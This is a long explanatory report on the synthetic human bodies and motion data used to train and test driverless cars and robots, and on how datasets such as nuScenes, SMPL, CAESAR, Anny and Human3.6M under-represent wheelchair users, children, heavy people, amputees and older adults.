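# Whose Bodies Appear in the Synthetic Humans Used to Train Robots and Driverless Cars

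## What are synthetic humans, and how do machines learn from them?

A synthetic human is a computer-generated person, with a body, movement and appearance, that engineers use to train or test driverless cars, delivery robots and humanoid robots. Researchers group these machines under the term "embodied AI", which means AI that controls a physical machine. Engineers usually assemble synthetic humans from 3D body models, recordings of people moving, and ready-made characters from game engines. All of these sources were made by scanning, filming or designing particular people, and other people were not included.

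Chris Urmson, director of Google's self-driving cars, showed a conference in Michigan a 2015 street scene that one car had encountered near the company's headquarters, in which a woman in an electric wheelchair chased a duck back and forth across an intersection. "I never would have come up with that scenario," Urmson said, according to Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets*. The car's policy in such situations was to stop and wait. Although the scene was strange, the woman was an ordinary member of the public, which raises the question of whether any given car's training data included anyone like her.

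Outsiders cannot check who appears in a company's private data, but they can check nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings from the United States and Singapore. The *data card nuScenes*, an unofficial summary, lists 208,240 boxes drawn around adults, 2,066 around children and 503 in the wheelchair category, or about one wheelchair box for every 400 adult boxes. When the nuScenes team set up its detection contest, it merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels. The class list in *nuScenes* (2020) shows that the team put children in the "pedestrian" class and wheelchairs in "void", so detecting wheelchairs did not improve a contestant's score. Other driving datasets do not allow this count because, as *PMMA* (2026) notes, their labels do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, walkers and canes, from pedestrians without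 them.

Synthetic humans could fill the hole, since a developer can in principle build anyone. Whom developers do build depends on their ingredients.

### How developers build a synthetic human

In *Learning from Synthetic Humans*, Varol, Romero and colleagues (2017) explain in unusual detail how they made SURREAL, a dataset of 6.5 million images of synthetic people.

1. They chose a body. They drew a person at random from CAESAR, a survey of 3D body scans, and approximated that person's build with SMPL, a parametric body model: a 3D mesh whose shape and pose depend on a short list of numbers. Ten of these numbers, the shape parameters, set height, build and proportions.
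2. They added a movement. It came from Carnegie Mellon University's library of motion capture, which records a moving person as the positions of markers over time. Software fitted the body model to the markers and so recovered both the performer's pose and the performer's build. The researchers then discarded the build and substituted the random one.
3. They wrapped a color image of skin and clothes around the mesh. Most images came from scans of 772 clothed outfits. The clothes are in effect body paint, with no cloth that hangs or folds.
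4. They placed the figure in front of a photograph of an empty kitchen, living room, bedroom or dining room, under random lighting, about eight meters from a virtual camera.
5. They rendered the picture and its labels together. The program that draws the image already holds the position of every surface, so it can also output which body part each pixel shows, how far away it is and where the joints are.

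The ten shape parameters capture more than 95% of the variation in body shape among the people in the survey. That figure does not account for kinds of bodies that nobody scanned. The swap in step 2 also separates build from gait, so a heavy body can walk exactly as a slim performer did. Mixing bodies and movements this way produces many new pairs but no new bodies or movements, a criticism that Mona Sloane, Abigail Jacobs and Emanuel Moss make of SURREAL in *The Measured Body*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

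Researchers still follow the same steps with better materials. For *BEDLAM2.0*, Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025) rendered 8 million images with 3D hair, shoes and 187 outfits, and had a designer size 50 of those outfits from XS to 6XL so that large bodies could wear real clothes. Their scenes contain no chairs or stairs to support a body, so they removed sitting and stair climbing, which would have left figures hovering in the air. This was physically reasonable, but it removed the posture of everyone who uses a wheelchair. It also lowered accuracy on real footage that included stair climbing, compared with training on the older version, which had kept those movements.

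Some synthetic people are no longer built this way. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative world model, a program that produces driving scenes, with camera images and matching laser-scanner (lidar) data, from a written prompt or a road layout. One of its examples is a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. Such a system has no list of body shapes to inspect, and which people it can draw convincingly depends on the videos it was trained on.

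### Four uses

Synthetic humans are most familiar as training data. A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in sensor data and marks each with a box, and developers train it on images where the right boxes are already known. Related programs predict what the person will do next. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to generate street scenes for training such programs. Only 9% of CARLA's own pedestrians cross the road, so *ARCANE-PedSynth* controls their movements directly and raises the share to as much as 75%. Each pedestrian is one of five characters, none with a mobility aid: business person, casual person, young person, parent with child, or elderly person. The elderly character makes up 10% of the crowd and walks at 0.6 to 1.0 meters per second.

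Developers also use synthetic humans to test finished detectors. They can freeze a scene, change one thing and see whether the detector fails, which *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) calls using synthetic data as a probe. An engineer could replace a man walking unaided with a man using a walking frame and keep the light, distance and background the same. Companies also test entire driving systems in simulation; Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes scenes in which all the sensor data is synthetic. Such tests find failures only on the kinds of people included in them. If the training and test sets draw on the same stock of bodies, the test will not show which bodies were missing from training.

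In simulators, a policy, the program that chooses a machine's actions, practices among synthetic humans whom it must avoid, follow or help. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) provides virtual homes where a robot learns to find a person and keep a safe distance. In its experiments, the robot learned to back out of the way at doors. To keep the simulation fast, it stores just 12 body shapes and animates all forward walking by looping one recorded walking cycle, so every person the robot meets has the same gait. This matters more for a policy than for a detector, because the policy is learning how people move and how much room they need. Among later platforms, *SONG* (2026) supplies 500 moving avatars, while *NavIsaacLab* (2026) lists customizable body types as future work.

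Humanoid robots learn from human bodies in a different sense, by copying them. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a commercial humanoid on motion capture. At each instant, the simulated robot earns a higher reward the closer its limbs come to the recorded pose. They began with about 700 hours of recordings and removed movements the robot could not physically perform, including stair climbing and sitting, which left 611 hours. Other projects also use movements that software has reconstructed from ordinary video, as in the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026). Gaps in this material limit how the robot moves but do not by themselves cause it to overlook anybody, so they need separate treatment from gaps in what detectors and driving policies learn.

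### Why developers use them

Developers usually turn to synthetic humans because real recordings contain too few rare events. Riaz and colleagues point out that crossings fill fewer than 10% of frames in real pedestrian recordings, that sudden dashes are rarer still, and that nobody can ethically stage a near-collision. Synthetic data also avoids the cost of labeling real images by hand, which is impractical for some labels, such as the depth of every pixel. Hand labels also contain mistakes, and *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (2025) cites this noise in explaining why synthetic data can match or beat real data for recovering 3D bodies from images. Privacy is another reason, since Tesch and colleagues observe that real images of people are typically taken from the internet without consent. The SURREAL team took its skin textures from real people, so it gave every figure the same average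 face.

Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *WheelPose*, add a reason to use synthetic data that is specific to disability. A wheelchair user may struggle to travel to a motion-capture studio or maneuver inside the rig, and some poses a studio asks for may be dangerous for a person with a motor impairment. Synthesizing the data avoids much of this difficulty and risk.

The case for synthetic data is therefore strongest for people missing from real recordings. Including them is hard partly for technical reasons. Tesch and colleagues call realistic contact between people and objects an open research problem, and depicting a person leaning on a walker requires such contact.

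### How to score a detector

Evaluators decide whether a detector has found someone by comparing its box with the correct one. Box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the correct box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the overlap is 67%. The person counts as found under a common threshold of 50%.

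Suppose five people are on a street, four on foot and one in a wheelchair. The detector draws five boxes, listed here from highest confidence to lowest.

| Box | What it contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person on foot | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2 | Person on foot | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 3 | Signpost | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 4 | Person on foot | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
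| 5 | Person on foot | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Recall is the share of people present whom the detector finds, here 80%. Miss rate is the share it misses, here 20%. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precision at each correct box divided by the number of people, here (100 + 100 + 75 + 80) / 5 = 71. With several classes of object, mAP is the mean of their APs.

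This detector's AP of 71 looks respectable, even though it missed every wheelchair user on the street. The failure is visible only when miss rates are calculated separately for people on foot (0%) and people in wheelchairs (100%). AP also depends on how strict the matching is, so APs from different benchmarks are not comparable. The nuScenes contest matches by distance on the ground instead of box overlap, and one detector's pedestrian AP there rises from 49.9 when its guess must fall within half a meter to 66.8 when it can be up to four meters off.

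### The domain gap

A model trained on simulated images tends to do worse on real ones. Researchers call the difference between the two kinds of data the domain gap, and *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) traces it to lighting, textures, object placement and scene composition.

Varol and colleagues happened to measure the drop in accuracy from synthetic to real images on people in wheelchairs. They trained a program on SURREAL to color in 14 body parts and scored it by how much its colored areas overlapped the correct ones (IoU again, applied to pixels instead of boxes). It scored 69.13% on unseen synthetic images and 40.10% on real photographs of people sitting in a wheelchair. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific dataset) with photographs of two such people raised the score on real photographs to 59.58%.

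Most of the drop to 40% may come from the move to real photographs rather than from leaving wheelchair users out of the training data. In the same paper, the synthetic-trained program scored 42.91%, barely better, on real images from a general laboratory dataset of everyday actions, although the two sets of images differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of movement better. When synthetic people were rendered with movements from that laboratory dataset instead of the Carnegie Mellon library, the score on the dataset's real images rose from 42.82% to 48.11%. On this evidence, the choice of movements in the training data makes a moderate difference.

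The common remedy is to combine synthetic and real data. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) cites work on car and pedestrian detectors in which fine-tuning on real images narrowed the gap more than mixing real and synthetic images. It warns, however, that differences in dataset size and class balance make many such comparisons hard to interpret. In some tasks the gap has nearly closed. Tesch and colleagues used only synthetic video to train two programs that track human motion, and both beat their published versions, which had also been trained on real footage.

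Companies seldom publish how much of their training data is synthetic. Waymo reports nearly 200 million autonomous miles on roads and billions in simulation, but not its ratio of synthetic to real training data. Its competitor Waabi claims a 99.7% "realism score" for its simulator, and other companies share no similar measurement, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi's score measures how closely a robotaxi's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road, not whose bodies the simulation includes. Nearly everything outsiders know about the bodies in training data therefore comes from public research datasets, so conclusions about commercial robotaxis have to be inferred from them.

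### From a missing body to an injury

The worry about synthetic humans involves four claims, each building on the one before: some people are missing from the data, detectors are worse at finding those people, machines then act less safely around them, and they are harmed as a result. Any of the first three claims can be true even if the next one is false.

It is easiest to establish which bodies are missing, because anyone can inspect a public dataset and its makers sometimes report what it lacks. Tesch and colleagues state that their synthetic bodies include no children or amputees, and that the movements come from healthy people without canes or walkers.

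Showing that detection is worse for some groups requires comparing their miss rates on real images. Huang and colleagues print a photograph of a wheelchair dancer whom a widely used pose-estimation program failed to detect, which proves that such a miss can happen but not how often. Even a reliable difference between groups would not establish the cause. A seated person is shorter, and the chair hides part of the legs, so the task may be harder. To show that the training data is responsible, someone has to add the missing people and retrain the program while keeping everything else the same.

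How well a car detects a person doesn't fully determine how safely it treats them. A detector may miss a person in one image and find them a moment later, or the car may brake for an obstacle it cannot identify. Google's car, for example, waited during a duck chase without needing a category for it. A car can also detect someone perfectly and still mispredict how they will move. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second crosses a seven-meter road in five seconds, but at 0.5 meters per second the crossing takes fourteen. A prediction program trained only on brisk walkers may predict that the road will be empty long before the slower person has finished crossing.

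Evidence of harm has to come from crash and injury records, which usually group all pedestrians together. Waymo told Axios that over 127 million miles its cars had 13 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. That average may or may not hide a higher risk for a small group. To find out, investigators would need to know how many of the injured pedestrians used a mobility aid and how many of the people the cars passed safely did.

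## Which body shapes, sizes and ages do the 3D body models cover?

Most research on synthetic humans uses SMPL or its successor SMPL-X, which adds movable fingers and a face. Developers can make any number of different people with SMPL, but each one combines the same few patterns of variation in body shape, learned from scans of about 3,800 adults. Any kind of body that these patterns can't produce will be missing from every dataset built on the model, however large the dataset is.

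### How SMPL makes a body

Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, in *SMPL* (2015), write the shape parameters as β and add 72 pose parameters, θ, which set how far each joint turns and which way the whole body faces. The formula that converts these numbers into a 3D surface is

M(β, θ) = W(T̄ + B_S(β) + B_P(θ), J(β), θ, w)

Its parts do the following.

1. T̄ is an average body in a rest pose. It is a mesh of 6,890 points joined into a surface.
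2. B_S(β) changes the build. It is a weighted sum, β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …, in which each S is a shape direction: a list of how far, and which way, every one of the 6,890 points should move. Doubling a β doubles the movement.
3. B_P(θ) corrects the surface for the pose. If a program simply rotates a forearm, the skin at the elbow caves in or bulges, so SMPL moves nearby points to compensate.
4. J(β) places 23 joints inside the reshaped body, because a tall person's knees are higher than a short person's.
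5. W is the skinning step. It turns the joints to the pose θ and carries the surface along. The weights w determine how strongly each point follows each part of the skeleton, so skin near the elbow moves partly with the upper arm and partly with the forearm.

Only the shape weights β and the pose θ change from one synthetic human to the next. The average body, the shape directions and the skeleton's layout stay fixed after training, so users can only create body shapes that combine the average body with a weighted sum of those directions.

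Loper and colleagues learned the pose corrections from 1,786 scans of just 40 people, who each held many poses. For the average body and the shape directions, they used scans of 1,700 men and 2,100 women from the CAESAR survey and built a separate model for each sex. They computed the directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the pattern of point movements along which the scanned people differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. This captures as much of the variation as possible for a given number of patterns.

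### Whom the CAESAR survey scanned

The US Air Force ran the CAESAR survey between 1997 and 2002 with a Dutch research organization and a group of companies, including car and clothing makers, that needed body measurements for design. Robinette, Blackwell and colleagues (2002) explain in *Civilian American and European Surface Anthropometry Resource (CAESAR)* that the survey aimed to represent the civilians of all NATO countries by measuring people in three. The team chose the United States because it had the largest and most diverse population in NATO, the Netherlands because it had the tallest, and Italy because it had one of the shortest. They scanned 4,431 volunteers: 2,375 in North America (one site was in Ottawa), 1,255 in the Netherlands and 801 in Italy.

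All of them were adults. The team recruited in three age bands, 18–29, 30–44 and 45–65, and its tables list only five people over 65. The North American sample has 394 white women aged 45–65 but only 25 Black men of the same age, and 506 of the 796 Italians in the age tables were under 30.

The survey team based its sample sizes on how precisely it wanted to estimate average height. Height within a group has a standard deviation of roughly 70 millimeters, so measuring (1.96 × 70 / 10)² = 188 people gives an average within 10 millimeters of the truth with 95% confidence. For groups that were hard to recruit, the team accepted a minimum of 30 people, which gives an average within 25 millimeters. This method works for estimating average height, but it can easily miss unusual bodies. If one person in a thousand has a certain kind of body, a random group of 30 has about a 3% chance of including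 even one.

The scanning procedure narrowed the sample further. For the standing scan, each volunteer stood straight with their feet on painted outlines and held both arms out from the hips. Bojanić, Wuhrer and colleagues (2025), in *Pose-independent 3D Anthropometry from Sparse Data*, point out that requiring this pose excludes people who can't hold it because of injury or disability. CAESAR also scanned people sitting on a stool, but this didn't replace the standing scan. The survey's list of demographic variables doesn't include disability, so it can't be used to count how many disabled people took part. Staff recorded "odd subject characteristics" in separate notes.

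Osman, Bolkart and Black (2020), in *STAR*, tested how much the choice of survey matters for ordinary adults by comparing CAESAR with SizeUSA, a later survey of more than 9,000 American adults. They learned shape directions from each survey and measured how much of the variation in the other those directions could explain. Neither survey was sufficient to explain the variation in the other. SMPL and their own model, STAR, each fitted unseen people more closely when trained on both surveys than on CAESAR alone. They also note that CAESAR's volunteers reflect the US population of 1990, and that every woman wore the same sports-bra-style top, which gave them a similar chest shape.

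*Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* reports that bodies drawn at random from SMPL-X's sex-neutral version averaged 172 centimeters in height, with an average body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of 25.5. Worldwide, 19-year-old women average 158.6 centimeters and 19-year-old men 170.8. A developer who samples SMPL-X at random therefore gets a crowd that is tall and heavy by global standards, though it includes few very heavy people, as the BMI figures below show.

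### Why rare bodies drop out

Some people with unusual body shapes probably took part in CAESAR, but PCA can still fail to capture those shapes. It ranks directions by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so a difference ranks highly if it is large or if many people share it.

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a fraction p of the scanned people have some trait, and that the trait puts them a distance d away from everyone else. The unit of distance is the standard deviation along an ordinary shape direction, so an ordinary direction has a variance of 1. The mean shifts slightly toward the people with the trait, to pd, which leaves them (1 − p)d from the mean and everyone else pd from it. Averaging the squares gives

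p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

With p = 0.001 and d = 10, the trait adds 0.001 × 0.999 × 100, or about 0.1. The table shows how this amount changes with the number of people who have the trait.

| People with the trait, out of 4,000 | p | d | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.0 |

If only four people in the survey have a trait, and it is ten times as extreme as an ordinary difference between bodies, it has a tenth of the variance of that ordinary difference, so PCA ranks it far down the list. About 40 people would need to have the trait for the variances to match. A model with ten shape parameters leaves out everything ranked below tenth. When software fits such a model to one of the four people, it returns the closest body those ten parameters allow, which is nearer to the average than the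 real person.

Adding parameters can recover some of the variation that PCA ranked low. SMPL and STAR can use up to 300, although Osman and colleagues observe that most research uses ten. More parameters don't help with the first row of the table, because a survey with no children in it has no information about children to recover. Filling that gap requires new data or a different way of building the model.

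Compression remains a problem in newer systems. *Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in SAM 3D Body* (2026) examines a program that reconstructs people from photographs using a body model called MHR. MHR compresses torso shape into 20 components, which, according to the paper, pulls bodies toward the average. MHR controls bone length separately, so the criticism applies more to torsos than to limb proportions.

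### Weight

CAESAR includes few heavy adults. Tesch and colleagues found that its BMIs are concentrated below 30, the usual threshold for obesity. For BEDLAM2.0 they therefore generated 1,615 bodies with BMIs from 18 to 41 (52 to 118 kilograms for a person 1.70 meters tall) and resampled them so that heavy bodies would appear more often.

Resampling is easy, and it helps because training data needs to include large bodies regularly. But it changes only how often they appear. The shape directions still come from the same scans, in which heavy people are a minority, and people with a BMI well above 41 are still missing.

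Clothing made the shortage worse in the first BEDLAM dataset, from 2023. Its 111 outfits came in a single size that did not fit large bodies, so every large person wore a clothing texture painted directly onto the skin. Programs trained on those images had no examples of loose clothing on a large body, which made it harder for them to learn to judge build through clothes. BEDLAM2.0 addresses this with larger outfits. Programs trained on it are more accurate overall, but it also has new cameras, shoes, hair and movements, so the overall gain does not show how much the heavier bodies helped.

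Weight also changes how a body folds and bulges as it moves, but SMPL doesn't model this. Its pose corrections depend only on the pose, θ, so when a slim person and a heavy person bend an elbow by the same angle, the skin of both shifts by the same amount. Osman and colleagues made STAR's corrections depend on build as well, using the shape direction that most closely follows BMI. The improvement on people not in the training data was modest but consistent. This detail hardly matters for detecting a distant pedestrian in a winter coat, but it matters more for a robot that has to touch or lift someone.

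### Age

SMPL's scans include no children, so researchers have had to find child bodies elsewhere. The earliest widely used source was SMIL, a model of infants. According to *Anny-Fit* (2026), it covers babies aged two to four months. Babies won't hold still in a set position for scanning, so SMIL's makers used color-and-depth video of infants moving freely, according to *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (Chatzichristodoulou, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2025).

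SMPL-A fills in the years between infant and adult by blending the two average bodies:

template = αT_C + (1 − α)T_A

Here T_C is the infant template from SMIL, T_A is the adult template from SMPL, and α runs from 0 for an adult to 1 for an infant. If the infant is 0.6 meters tall and the adult 1.7 meters, then α = 0.5 gives a child of 1.15 meters, with every point on the surface halfway between its infant and adult positions. Real children do not grow in a straight line from the infant shape to the adult one, and the model was not corrected with scans of school-age children. SMPL-A also keeps SMPL's adult shape directions, so its children become heavier or lighter in the same pattern as adults.

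Even this rough approximation is much better than using an adult model. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues ran three programs based on adult body models on photographs of infants, and all three estimated an average height of about 1.7 meters. On images of children aged 6 to 10, whose height averaged 1.33 meters according to a depth camera, their averages were between 1.70 and 1.74 meters. The researchers' own program, which uses SMPL-A, estimated 0.70 meters for the infants and 1.46 for the children, which is still 13 centimeters too tall for the older group. They also trained their program on extra images of children, so SMPL-A does not account for all of the improvement.

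A program that misjudges a person's size may also misjudge their distance, because a small person nearby and a large person farther away can look the same size in a single photograph. If it mistakes a 1.33-meter child for a 1.7-meter adult, it may place the child 10 meters from the camera when the child is 7.8 meters away. Lidar measures distance directly, so the risk is greatest for machines that rely on one camera.

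Anny, which researchers at NAVER LABS Europe introduced in 2025, is based on MakeHuman instead of body scans. MakeHuman is free software in which volunteer artists have spent years sculpting adjustable human figures. The artists made 1,136 versions of the body, each for a particular combination of characteristics such as age, sex, weight and muscle, and Anny interpolates between them. Each characteristic is a slider from 0 to 1. On the age slider, "child" is at one third and "young" at two thirds, so a setting of 0.5 mixes the two equally. The researchers then adjusted how often each setting occurs until the heights and BMIs of random Anny bodies matched growth standards from the World Health Organization (WHO).

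Anny covers infants to old people in one model, and can also produce an adult 2.4 meters tall. To compare its range with that of SMPL-X, extended with blended child bodies, the researchers drew 8,000 bodies from each model and tried to reproduce them with the other. Anny reproduced the SMPL-X bodies with an average error of 3.2 millimeters. The extended SMPL-X reproduced the Anny bodies with an average error of 5.0 millimeters, and had no close equivalent for many of them, especially some of the very tall ones. This shows that Anny has the wider range, though that is useful only if its bodies resemble real people.

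Anny fits real adults slightly less accurately than the scan-based models do. Across 400 scans, its average error was 2.5 millimeters, against 1.9 for SMPL-X with 300 shape parameters, and it reproduced the skin folds of heavy people less well. On three commercial scans of children, its error was 2.0 millimeters, against 3.2 for SMPL-X. Three scans are very few, but *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* reports that no public collection of child scans exists. At the distances at which cars detect pedestrians, half a millimeter of extra error is a negligible drawback for a model that includes children.

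A more serious drawback is that Anny's bodies reflect what artists believe people look like. Its makers warn that the sliders encode the artists' stereotypes and should not be treated as an accurate record of age, sex or ethnicity. The WHO figures correct height and BMI, but not a stoop, a thickened waist or the proportions of a face. Because those figures are growth standards for young people, the oldest bodies depend mainly on the artists' judgment. The scan-fitting tests include no separate result for old people, so Anny's coverage of old age is less well supported than its coverage of childhood.

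Adoption will also take time, because *Anny-Fit* notes that Anny lacks the large training datasets and software support that SMPL has. One way around this is SOMA, which NVIDIA released in March 2026. It is a shared mesh and 77-joint skeleton that can take its body from any of five sources, including SMPL-X, MHR and Anny (Saito, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SOMA*). Developers can use it to apply a movement recorded for SMPL to one of Anny's child bodies. Anny is the only one of the five sources that can represent anyone under 18. However, SOMA uses the same set of pose corrections for every body, so a toddler's knee and a heavy adult's knee receive the same adjustment.

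### Asymmetry and missing limbs

SOMA also has its own shape model, trained on 9,326 scans from SizeUSA, 303 from a commercial collection and some bodies generated by another model. Before running PCA, Saito and colleagues added a mirror image of every body to enforce left-right symmetry. For each person with a shorter left leg, the training data therefore includes a mirrored copy with a shorter right leg, and the average body is perfectly symmetric.

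Lopsided bodies are still possible in principle with mirroring, but PCA separates the variation into directions that change both sides alike and directions that change them in opposite ways. A one-sided trait is a mixture of the two, so its variance splits in half. If the rare trait worth 0.1 in the earlier example affected only one side, it would contribute 0.05 to each kind of direction and rank even lower. SOMA keeps 128 components, so mild asymmetries are more likely to be kept than they would be with ten.

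SMPL is also biased toward symmetry. Loper and colleagues penalized differences between the left and right sides of their 40 subjects while learning the model's joints and pose corrections. They report that the model gave reasonable results without the penalty, but that they added it because symmetric bodies were more intuitive for animators. This is harmless for most purposes, but it removes part of what makes someone's body distinctive if they have a curved spine or one arm thinner than the other.

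More scans would not enable the SMPL formula to represent a missing limb, because it can move the model's 6,890 points but cannot delete any of them or change how they connect. The skeleton also always has two elbows and two knees. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* acknowledges that all existing models, including Anny, assume a person with four limbs. PCA needs this uniformity because it compares the position of the same point on every body, and a scan of a person without a left foot has nothing to match with the left foot's points.

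In *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada, Gois and Takahashi (2026) explain how this affects which disabilities appear in virtual worlds. Designers can add a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a prosthetic leg to a standard body as a separate object, but an absent limb requires changes to the mesh, the skeleton and the animation. As a result, people with limb differences who do not use a prosthesis are the least likely to appear.

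*AJAHR* (Cho, Choi and Choi, 2025) represents amputation without rebuilding SMPL. SMPL normally places a point on the shin by multiplying its offset from the knee by a rotation matrix and adding the result to the knee's position. If the matrix contains only zeros, the offset becomes zero and the point lands on the knee. Setting the matrices for the knee and every joint below it to zero collapses the whole lower leg into one spot, so the leg appears to end there. SMPL's designers never intended this input, because a matrix of zeros is not a rotation, but the existing software accepts it.

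The researchers used this trick to make A3D, a set of more than a million images of synthetic people with amputations ranging from a hand to a full leg. They then used it to train a program that reconstructs a body from a photograph. Because an amputated arm can look like an arm hidden behind someone's back, the program includes a step that classifies each limb as intact or as ending at one of three levels. Earlier programs often added a limb that wasn't there. The new one reconstructed amputees more accurately and remained competitive on everyone else. The comparison was uneven because the earlier programs had never trained on amputees, but it does show that synthetic bodies can supply at least some of the missing training data.

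Yamada and colleagues note that limbs in A3D can end only at a joint, so the method cannot represent a leg that ends halfway down the shin. It also cannot represent many of the conditions people are born with, such as a partly formed hand. The poses in A3D come from people with all their limbs, so a figure with one leg may stand in a way that only a person with two legs could.

Other tools allow finer control but require manual work or cover a narrower range of bodies. CALA, a clinical system built on MakeHuman, has sliders that make each segment of an arm thinner or thicker, on one side only if necessary, or remove the arm completely. Someone has to set the sliders by hand, which is practical for one patient but slow for thousands of figures. DreamAble, an earlier project by Yamada and colleagues, generates figures from written descriptions but covers only upper-limb differences.

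Prostheses are easier to add to a virtual body than to reconstruct from a photograph. *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2026) tests programs on people who wear running-specific prostheses. A body model has no points for a prosthesis and cannot capture its shape, while a program without a body model can trace the prosthesis but has no information about how a human body fits together. The paper therefore uses a body model for the natural joints and free-form reconstruction for the prosthesis. Making the two pieces the right size relative to each other is the difficult part. Errors are larger for people with two prostheses because they have fewer natural joints that the software can use to align the pieces.

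## Whose movements are in the motion-capture data?

A body model such as SMPL gives a synthetic human its shape but not its movement. Developers usually take the movement from motion capture of a different person, in which cameras track markers on the performer's body and software infers the positions of the bones and joints. The big public motion-capture libraries include no one documented as old, and the creators of several never recorded who took part.

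### The cadaver studies

After the Second World War, the US Air Force funded two studies of how a body moves in a cockpit, one on pilots' range of motion and the other on protection against impacts. The researchers cut up cadavers to get their measurements, eight in the first study and six in the second. Sloane, Jacobs and Moss, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describe all fourteen as older white men. *The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2024) describes only the first eight that way. It reports that the other six were men "in good overall condition", which ruled out obesity, wasting, major surgery and differences present from birth.

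The researchers wanted the mass, center of gravity and moment of inertia (resistance to turning) of each body segment. Nobody can weigh a living person's calf separately, so both teams wrote formulas that estimate these quantities from height, weight, limb length and limb volume. Because limb volume is hard to measure, later researchers dropped it by assuming that every segment is rigid and equally dense throughout. They tested their formulas against the results from the eight cadavers. Harvey and colleagues trace those results through to current software from Vicon, the dominant brand of capture system in the papers they reviewed.

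The formulas mainly affect the calculated forces. Suppose a formula puts a man's lower leg and foot at 4.8 kilograms, with the center of gravity 0.25 meters from the knee. Holding the leg out straight then takes a turning force at the knee of 4.8 × 9.8 × 0.25, or about 11.8 newton-meters. If his leg has lost muscle after a spinal injury and really weighs 3.6 kilograms, the true figure is 8.8, and the software overestimates the load by a third. The angle of his knee stays the same because it comes from the markers. An error like this matters a great deal in rehabilitation or in software that monitors how warehouse workers lift, but much less in animating a synthetic pedestrian, which requires only positions and angles.

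*Making Bodies* (Sloane, Jacobs and Moss, 2025) argues that many datasets also inherit assumptions about bodies from Vicon's software, because it fits the skeleton from which they take their joint positions. That is plausible for general assumptions, such as that a person has four limbs and uses no walking aid. Whether the cadaver figures themselves influence joint positions is harder to establish, because the fitting procedure is proprietary.

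Harvey and colleagues' criticism of how engineers validate new systems is easier to check. They reviewed 278 papers on measuring bodies and movement, and found that 97% of the papers that validated a system did so by comparing it with an existing one. A system that agrees well enough can then become the standard for testing later ones. In 2005, for example, researchers found that a pressure-sensing walkway called GAITRite agreed strongly, though not perfectly, with Vicon. Twelve years later, another team used GAITRite as the "gold standard" for testing shoe insoles.

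Two systems can also agree because they share an error. Skin and fat slide over bone, so a marker on the skin can move when the bone beneath it does not. Some researchers fix the old system's markers onto the new system's sensors, which makes both slide together. Agreement between the systems then doesn't show that either has followed the bone. This sliding tends to be worse for people with more or looser soft tissue, yet only two of the 37 people in the early studies that measured it were recorded as overweight. Only 12% of the validation papers checked whether accuracy differed between groups of people. Three compared age groups and two compared body types.

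### Human3.6M, Carnegie Mellon and AMASS

Human3.6M (Ionescu, Papava and colleagues, 2014) is a standard benchmark for programs that estimate a person's pose from an image. It contains recordings of 11 professional actors, five women and six men, with BMIs from 17 to 29. The actors improvised around 15 everyday scenarios, such as eating, phoning and walking a dog (Sloane and her coauthors count 17). Four cameras filmed the same performances at 50 frames a second, so the 3.6 million poses in the name amount to about five hours of acting.

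Ionescu and colleagues remark that "perfect" walkers are uncommon on busy streets, and for variety they included several kinds of asymmetrical walking, such as walking with a hand in a pocket or a bag on one shoulder. The asymmetry in these examples comes from what the person is doing, and the actors could also walk symmetrically. All the cameras could see an actor only within a space of about four meters by three, so someone walking at 1.4 meters per second would cover its length in under three seconds.

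Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture library, the source of SURREAL's movements, lists 144 "subjects". According to Sloane and colleagues, each subject is a skeleton that the software was calibrated to, and the same person may appear as several. Counts of the people differ. The AMASS archive counts 97 in the part of the library it used, while *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (Yu, Wang and Zheng, 2025) counts 109. The library has no readily available demographic information. A German robotics group copied the recordings into its KIT Whole-Body Human Motion Database and created an entry for each subject. The entry for Carnegie Mellon's subject 131, *Details Subject #994* (2016), gives a height of 1.719 meters, but the gender and weight fields are empty and the age is "None".

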